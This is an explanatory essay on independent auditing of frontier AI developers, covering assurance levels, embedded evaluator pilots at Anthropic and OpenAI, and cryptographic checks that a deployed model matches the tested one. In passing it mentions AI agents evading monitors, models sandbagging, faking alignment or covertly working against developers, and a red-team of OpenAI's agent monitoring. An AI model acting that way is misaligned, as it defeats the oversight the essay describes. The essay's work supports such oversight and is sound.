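An old way to check secret information is to show it to someone both sides trust, who then reports only a conclusion. Accountants fill this role when they audit a company's books, as do a buyer's advisers when they review the private files of a firm for sale. Brundage and colleagues want the leading AI developers to undergo a similar check, which they call frontier AI auditing. Outsiders with deep but secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

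Under this arrangement the developer has to trust the auditor to keep its secrets, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs to be competent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for people who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have accepted its training. Such people are scarce, and the British sandbagging contest showed that even skilled testers can clear a model they should have flagged. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, says results are difficult to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods.

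Independence is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit and that their pay should not depend on what they find. Even then, an auditor may go easy on a client to be hired again. Other industries deal with this by treating a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees. That limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few leading developers. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

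In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) estimates that each company will invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but would prefer pooled or government funding.

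The auditor also has to be secure, since one that audits several developers holds secrets from all of them. The nonprofit evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026 that it describes as near-misses (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive either time.

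Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions from other fields. Auditors can work in the developer's offices on monitored laptops. Different auditors can examine different parts of the company so that none sees everything, or a "clean team" can see the secrets but stay out of decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest.

### What a clean report is worth

How much a clean report should reassure a reader depends on how often the auditor would have found and reported a problem. Let *f* be the probability that the developer's claim is false before the audit, *d* the probability that the auditor reports a problem if the claim is false, and *a* the probability that it wrongly objects to a true claim. After a clean report, the probability that the claim is false is

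*f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

Suppose one claim in five is false, and the auditor finds 70 percent of false claims and wrongly objects to 5 percent of true ones. A clean report lowers the probability that a claim is false from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If the auditor keeps quiet about a quarter of the problems it finds, for fear of losing access, a clean report lowers the probability only to about 11 percent.

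Readers can't work out *d* from the auditor's conclusion alone. They also need to know how long the auditor spent, what it saw and whether it could choose what to examine.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to give readers that information in a standard form. Each level includes the access offered at the levels below it.

| Level and duration | Access | Methods | What it can detect | What it can still miss |
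|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; brief attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
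| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box use of key systems; samples of training logs; records of compute, decisions and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; looking for sandbagging; comparing the audited model with the one in use | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
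| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Automatic monitoring of models and compute; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Logs that show any tampering; full access for several separate audit teams | Surprise inspections; taking chips apart to look for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

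At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are designed to deal with a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

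Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the third level was at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Both require accounting for a company's computing power well enough to show that none of it went into a secret training run, which is technically hard. The third also requires cryptographic records of how each model was trained, and the fourth requires chips that can prove what they have been running. Someone other than the developer would have to pay for a third-level audit, and an oversight body would have to check the auditors. The fourth level would probably need a government to enforce access and handle classified information. Brundage and colleagues thought that with significant investment the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

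Price is a smaller obstacle. Their very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level, and several million dollars a year for the top two. These amounts are small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every certificate should name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and should lapse when any of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

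### When a developer refuses

A refusal to show logs is stronger evidence of guilt when the developer could have shown them to a trusted auditor. In the earlier example, one developer in ten had broken a rule, and most honest developers refused to show their logs to protect their methods, so a refusal was almost no evidence of guilt. Suppose that developers can show the logs to an auditor who will keep them confidential, and that only one in ten honest developers still refuses. If every rule-breaker refuses, the probability that a refusing developer has broken the rule is about 53 percent, up from 11 percent in the earlier example.

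If a company withholds records from its financial auditors without a good reason, the auditors say so in their opinion and the company's reputation suffers. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same, with an arbitrator available when an auditor and a company disagree about whether the reason was good.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. People in the field call this arrangement embedded evaluation.

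Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories it defined in advance. Anthropic also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories.

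METR had earlier reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report without a team embedded at the company, reading a fuller text than the public one. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review, each with an appendix on its methods. That kind of review tests the developer's written argument, but an embedded team can also see what the developer left out of it.

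### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations, each with its own task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults.

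Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, is the least like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, and Mowshowitz quotes its rules on publication.

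| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six people | Six people, for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| What they see | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their full written reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts |
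| What the company may remove | Material in predefined sensitive categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. The pilot is similar in length to an assessment at the lowest assurance level, but its access to training transcripts and safety documents is closer to what Brundage and colleagues expect at the second.

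OpenAI can also affect when findings appear. Its principles for outside assessors allow time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). There is good reason for a short delay if a report describes a way around a safeguard, because publishing at once would help people misuse the model. But a long delay can leave the public relying on a model for months after an evaluator found it unsafe.

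The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction, because a developer's most capable model may be one of them. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can publish results only about models OpenAI has released. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will read them, even if the public can't.

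### Disputes over access and publication

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing", and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

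Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may report that OpenAI declined. The limit on publishing protects readers from rumors, but it could also discourage an employee from mentioning a problem that left no written record. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

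The companies had bargained over these terms for weeks. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to its unnamed sources, the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

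Both precautions have drawbacks. Employees who watched the evaluators would see the tests, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this. If the second rule covered whole organisations instead of individual staff, each auditor would depend on a single client.

Outside evaluators can find serious problems even with limited access. Before the November agreements, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid detection, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. A tester with only chat access could not have discovered that this monitoring was missing. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

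### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR published its most revealing report under such terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters because some researchers fear that AI systems will soon build their successors faster than people can keep them under control.

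METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment it could redact anything that wasn't public, not just information in the predefined categories in its October announcement. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

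This conflict is hard to avoid because the evidence and the trade secret are nearly the same. The best proof that AI has sped up research would be details of what the AI did and how well it worked, and a rival could copy those details. One person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as vital intellectual property.

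METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Even so, the public learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested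 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. An outsider who can read both versions is well placed to catch such omissions.

### Whether there are claims to audit

Some researchers doubt that auditing is the right model yet. An accountant compares a company's books with detailed rules that took generations to develop. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that if developers and evaluators have to rely on judgement, the evidence should be public, because the field can't develop standards from verdicts without seeing the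 basis for them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to solve the first half of this problem by having developers state their safety claims so that evaluators can try to disprove them. Apollo's OpenAI project follows that design and tests four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. A developer could publish such claims without revealing any secrets but might have to withhold much of the evidence for them, so Cotra's objection would still apply to the auditor's conclusions.

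A partial answer is to have more than one auditor examine the same evidence. If two teams that disagree about AI risk in general reach the same conclusion from the unredacted files, readers have less reason to worry that the conclusion reflects one team's opinions. However, the developer then has to trust twice as many people with its secrets.

### Governments as testers

Government testers can have security clearances and use classified knowledge about weapons that no private auditor is allowed to see. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does this work. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were voluntary, in August 2024 under an earlier name. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested models before release, by agreement with their developers.

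These tests have found faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Such a report is easy to believe because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. A government test that finds no problem is harder for outsiders to judge, because they need to know what the testers tried, and details of the most sensitive tests are the least likely to become public.

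A government also has its own interests in the result. It may want to buy the model, or want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. A foreign government would have particular reason to doubt an evaluation that found no problems.

In autumn 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling that pledge. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that Altman had promised more in September. A developer can easily keep such a pledge if it chooses the evaluators and sets their terms.

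### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and, when they release a new advanced model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers must disclose in the report the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, much as METR did with Anthropic's report. Until then, the developer judges for itself what counts as a trade secret. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027,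 takes a similar approach.

The EU gives its regulators stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Officials must keep what they learn confidential. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for these models in August 2026.

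A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for evaluators and found none. They publish only summaries of their safety reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but they give the regulator a much fuller version. The European system thus resembles a confidential audit in which the trusted third party is a public authority that the developer did not choose.

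### A secret that Britain confirmed

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, so the public had to take the claim on trust. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

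Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The agency's confirmation is credible because it employs specialists in cryptography and, unlike the two companies, does not profit if people believe that AI models are extraordinarily capable. This makes it much less likely that the announcement was a mistake or a publicity stunt. The confirmation would be weaker evidence if the agency had relied on the American assessment instead of having its own mathematicians check the argument, because both governments' opinions would then rest on the same assessment.

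People's actions are also evidence. Both companies brought their own move to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, which takes money and effort. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the country's most sensitive networks to speed up the same move.

This confirmation is probably enough for someone who runs a bank's computers, who can sensibly switch to the newer standards sooner without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. But it does little to show what the unreleased models can do, because it leaves open how severe the weaknesses are, how much of the work human experts did and how many attempts it took. By contrast, anyone with a computer could check the Riemann proof, although they couldn't tell how much of it was Claude's work either.

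The discovery also affects auditing. Brundage and colleagues say that even their highest level of audit could miss a few things, including unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. That level relies on cryptographic logs to show that nobody has altered a record, so auditors who build such logs now have a reason to use the newer standards from the start.

The companies could offer stronger evidence without publishing their methods. For many kinds of cryptography, an outsider can set a puzzle that nobody should be able to solve, such as forging a signature for a key chosen at random, and check the answer in seconds. A correct answer would prove that the attack works, but the choice of puzzle would reveal to rivals and criminals which algorithm is weak.

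## Confirming that the model in use is the model that was tested

Customers learn little from even a thorough audit if the developer serves them a different model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call it fairwashing when a dishonest developer shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one. A developer could hide dangerous abilities in the same way, by showing auditors a weaker model.

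Models also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes two cases. When Moonshot AI compared companies that serve its open-weight model Kimi K2, some companies' versions scored only 61 to 72 percent for similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of tool use. At Anthropic, a bug that stopped the servers from choosing the most likely next words went unnoticed for weeks, so the model sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. A check of the weights alone would have missed this bug.

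### What counts as the same model

In the narrowest sense, two servers run the same model if they hold identical weights. But a model's answers also depend on how the server does the arithmetic and on the software around the model.

| What can change | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on new examples | New abilities or lost safeguards |
| Number format | 4 bits per weight instead of 16 | Cheaper to run, but sometimes less accurate |
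| Sampling settings | More randomness in the choice of words | More varied, sometimes erratic answers |
| Hidden instructions | A new system prompt | Answers that favour the company's products |
| Tools and filters | Web search added, or a filter removed | Success at tasks the model failed in tests |
| Reasoning budget | Ten times as much text before answering | Solutions to harder problems |

Papers differ on what must match for a deployed model to count as the tested one. The "specification" that Karvonen and colleagues check covers the weights, number format and sampling settings. It does not mention tools or a reasoning budget, which matter a great deal for a claim that a model cannot do something. For example, 300 failures without web search are poor evidence that the model would also fail with it. For safety purposes, a deployed system is therefore the same as the tested one only if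 it has the same weights and every other item in the table stays within limits stated in the test report.

Some cases are still hard to classify, such as when evaluators test a model at 16 bits per weight and the developer serves it at 8 bits to save money. The files differ completely, although the answers may hardly change. The evaluators could test both versions or state in advance how large a difference they would accept. The direction of a change can also matter. A smaller reasoning budget is unlikely to undermine a claim that the model cannot design a toxin, but it could easily undermine one that it gives reliable medical advice.

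### Committing to a file

A developer can commit to a specific file of model weights by publishing its hash when the evaluators run their tests. A hash is a short code computed from a file of any size by a public procedure called a hash function. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. Months later, a verifier can hash the file on the developer's servers and check whether the codes match.

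The hash of a model's weights reveals practically nothing about them. But a system prompt is short enough that a rival might guess its wording, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it and keep the number secret until the check.

A commitment is easy to make and identifies an exact file of weights, but it doesn't show that the file is the one in use. A developer could keep the committed weights for inspectors while serving customers a different model, or could have given the evaluators a different model. The verifier needs evidence that the committed file produced the test results and is producing today's answers. Attestation and recomputation are two ways to get it.

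### How a chip attests to what it is running

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

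When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the lowest-level code up to the program that runs the model. That program can hash the weights as it loads them. The chip then signs a report containing these hashes, called measurements. The verifier supplies a random number that the report must include, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The report also contains a new encryption key made inside the sealed environment, so the verifier knows that its connection ends there and not at another machine. If every measurement matches the expected value, the verifier can send its data.

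A matching measurement is useful only if the verifier knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone can turn the public source code into exactly the same program and so obtain the same measurement. Without them, a verifier can tell that the software has not changed but not which software it is. Even known software may be unsafe if it lets administrators log in remotely, because one of them could alter the program after the chip has signed the report. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a sealed environment does not by itself stop a program from sending data out over the network.

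Companies already sell services of this kind. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A hash of the weights alone would not reveal changes to the software or the system prompt.

To connect a test with later use, the evaluators' machine and the customers' machines have to attest to the same weights. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper suggests making this a requirement, since it could catch a developer that submits a weaker model for evaluation. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

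### Trusting the chip and whoever owns it

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip maker. If the maker mishandles its certification keys, or secretly helps the operator, the signatures prove nothing. Trask and colleagues note that nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the chip's lowest-level software, because its source code is secret. They are somewhat reassured that this software is identical for every customer, which makes it hard for an operator to target one victim. This may be enough for two companies in the same country, though probably not for rival states.

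The developer or its cloud supplier usually keeps the chips in its own building, so the party under suspicion can open them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, notes that current systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could produce valid-looking reports about software the chip never ran. MIRI says today's chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. Sealed enclosures that record tampering would help, but someone would have to install and inspect them.

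The security firm CENSUS examined attestation on Google's cloud for machines that combine Intel processors with Nvidia H100 AI chips. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports that the basic guarantees worked as intended but that the firm found weaknesses to fix. The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found could also matter, because attestation depends on digital signatures.

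### Why identical runs give different answers

In recomputation, the developer logs the model's inputs and outputs. The verifier reruns a random sample of the records with the committed weights on a machine it trusts, and compares the results. This requires no sealed chip in the developer's data centre.

However, running the same model on the same input again often gives a different answer. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference is enough to change a word,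 which then affects the words that follow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B received the same input 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of words, and gave 80 different outputs.

Special software can remove this variation if the chip, the model and the program all stay the same. Large companies often use several types of chip and keep changing their software, so a verifier will usually have to allow for some variation.

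### Comparing words within a tolerance

DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, makes use of how models choose words. At each step the model gives every possible token (a word or part of a word) a score. The software adds some random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *l*<sub>*i*</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *l*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score for token *i*, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the noise, and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to allow. The noise looks random, but a starting number called the seed determines all of it. A verifier with the same weights and seed should therefore compute nearly the same totals.

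The verifier then computes how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the verifier's totals are 9.41 for "river" and 9.40 for "stream", and the provider's answer contains "stream". Rounding could easily cause this gap of 0.01. If the total for "stream" had been 6.2, the gap of 3.21 would be hard to explain if the provider were running the right model. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold, which it sets by measuring honest runs on trusted machines.

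In practice, over 98 percent of tokens match exactly. The check is quicker than the original run because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. The seed has to be fixed beforehand, or a dishonest provider could search for one that made its answer look right.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open-weight models, using about a million tokens per configuration. The table shows roughly how many tokens it took to detect each change when the threshold was set to falsely flag 1 percent of honest batches.

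| Change | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B, with verifier and provider on different chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits instead of 16 | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Working memory at 8 bits instead of 16 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Detected, with large samples |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most | Not reliably detected |

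When both sides used the same type of chip and software, DiFR also detected the small temperature change in Qwen3-30B. A different way of combining the gaps helped on mixed hardware. The largest model in the study is far smaller than the leading ones. One common program for running models differed from the others by as much as the 8-bit memory did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. They say that users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise, and the same problem arises with 8-bit memory.

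### Comparing the model's internal activity

Comparing tokens is a coarse test, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same word. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's activations instead. For every 32 new tokens, the provider saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the final layer, which rounding affects least. The verifier reruns the text and compares its own values with the fingerprint. In the usual 16-bit format, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the others differ too much on average.

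Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, and the fingerprints for a billion tokens of output would take about 8 gigabytes. Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models of about 8 to 10 billion weights. It detected every change of model, prompt or number format they tried and raised no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold does not work for smaller deviations, such as some reductions in number format. Their own fingerprint detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than earlier methods.

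A more serious weakness of fingerprints is that they show only that the text and the activations match, not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their fingerprint has this weakness. A provider could write an answer by other means, run it through the approved model to get a valid fingerprint, and send both. Fingerprints would still deter a company that wants to save money, since it would have to run the expensive model anyway, but not a developer that wants to hide how its real model behaves. Comparing tokens under a fixed seed would detect the substitution, because the approved model would have chosen different words.

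Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require rerunning the whole model. The provider commits to every activation behind an answer. The verifier picks one number in the output at random and checks that it follows from the weights and the numbers in the layer before. It then picks one of those numbers and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Preparing the evidence takes the provider milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. In experiments, the check always caught a substitute model that behaved very differently, but it is not designed to catch one that behaves almost the same. The check also reveals some of the weights and activations to the verifier.

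### How many answers to rerun

A provider that substitutes another model only occasionally is harder to catch. If one answer in 100 comes from a substitute, 300 random reruns have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such answer. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is only 3 percent. False alarms add to the difficulty. If the threshold wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, a verifier who reruns 300 answers at the one-in-100 rate would expect about three false alarms alongside about three real substitutions. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but needs more tokens per answer. Recomputation is therefore good at showing that a provider has not switched models for everyone, but weak at detecting a switch that affects only a few chosen customers.

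It also requires complete and truthful logs, including any reasoning that the developer hides from users. Because the logs contain users' private conversations and the rerun requires the weights, the verifier of a secret model would probably still have to work on the developer's premises or use a sealed environment.

Anyone can check a company that serves an open-weight model by asking it questions with the randomness turned off and comparing its answers with those of a local copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this on a small scale with companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Without seeds or weights, outsiders can only compare the statistics of many answers, which a provider may be able to imitate. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its answers looked as predictable, on average, as the original's. A simple statistical test then did little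 better than chance at detecting the change, but DiFR still detected it. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists as an open question how far outside tests can reveal a changed prompt or filter when the developer is trying to hide the change.

### An exam that neither side can read

Sealed hardware can also settle the standoff between a developer that won't hand over its model and an evaluator that won't hand over its questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the goal mutual privacy. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

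1. The developer and the evaluator agree on an evaluation. One of them rents a machine with a sealed environment, which gives it the power to switch the machine off but no other privilege.
2. Each side asks the machine for a signed report and checks the measurements.
3. If necessary, each side shares a fake model or fake questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real ones.
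4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator sends in the questions and the code that scores the answers.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. The machine runs nothing without both approvals.
6. The machine runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

The code under review can contain secrets too. A developer may want to hide how its model's layers fit together, but the evaluator has to know that the hidden part won't copy the questions and send them out. PySyft lets each side black out lines of code, then confirms that those lines use only approved functions, such as addition and multiplication, that cannot send data anywhere.

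The procedure protects both sides' secrets, but it does not show that the developer loaded the same model that its customers use. To show this, the machine would also have to hash the weights and include the hash in the results, so that anyone could compare it with an attestation from the servers that customers use.

### What the pilots achieved

The first trial, in 2024, involved OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they ran GPT-2, an old public model whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights, on five rows of a biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but the machine needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest preparing and approving the code,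 even though everyone was on the same call. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that, because both the model and the data were public, the trial did not show that either side would trust the system with a real secret.

Google took that step in 2026. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, used questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The model ran on one Nvidia H100 chip. Trask and colleagues cite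 an Nvidia figure of less than 5 percent for the extra computing such a system requires.

The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not independently rebuild the operating system to confirm its measurements, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google owned the model, the cloud and part of the system meant to hide the questions from Google. Trask and colleagues disclose all these limits and plan to work on them.

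The pilot may also have leaked a little about the model's size, which Google does not publish. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. If that memory held all the model's weights, there were at most 40 billion of them at 16 bits each, or 80 billion at 8 bits each.

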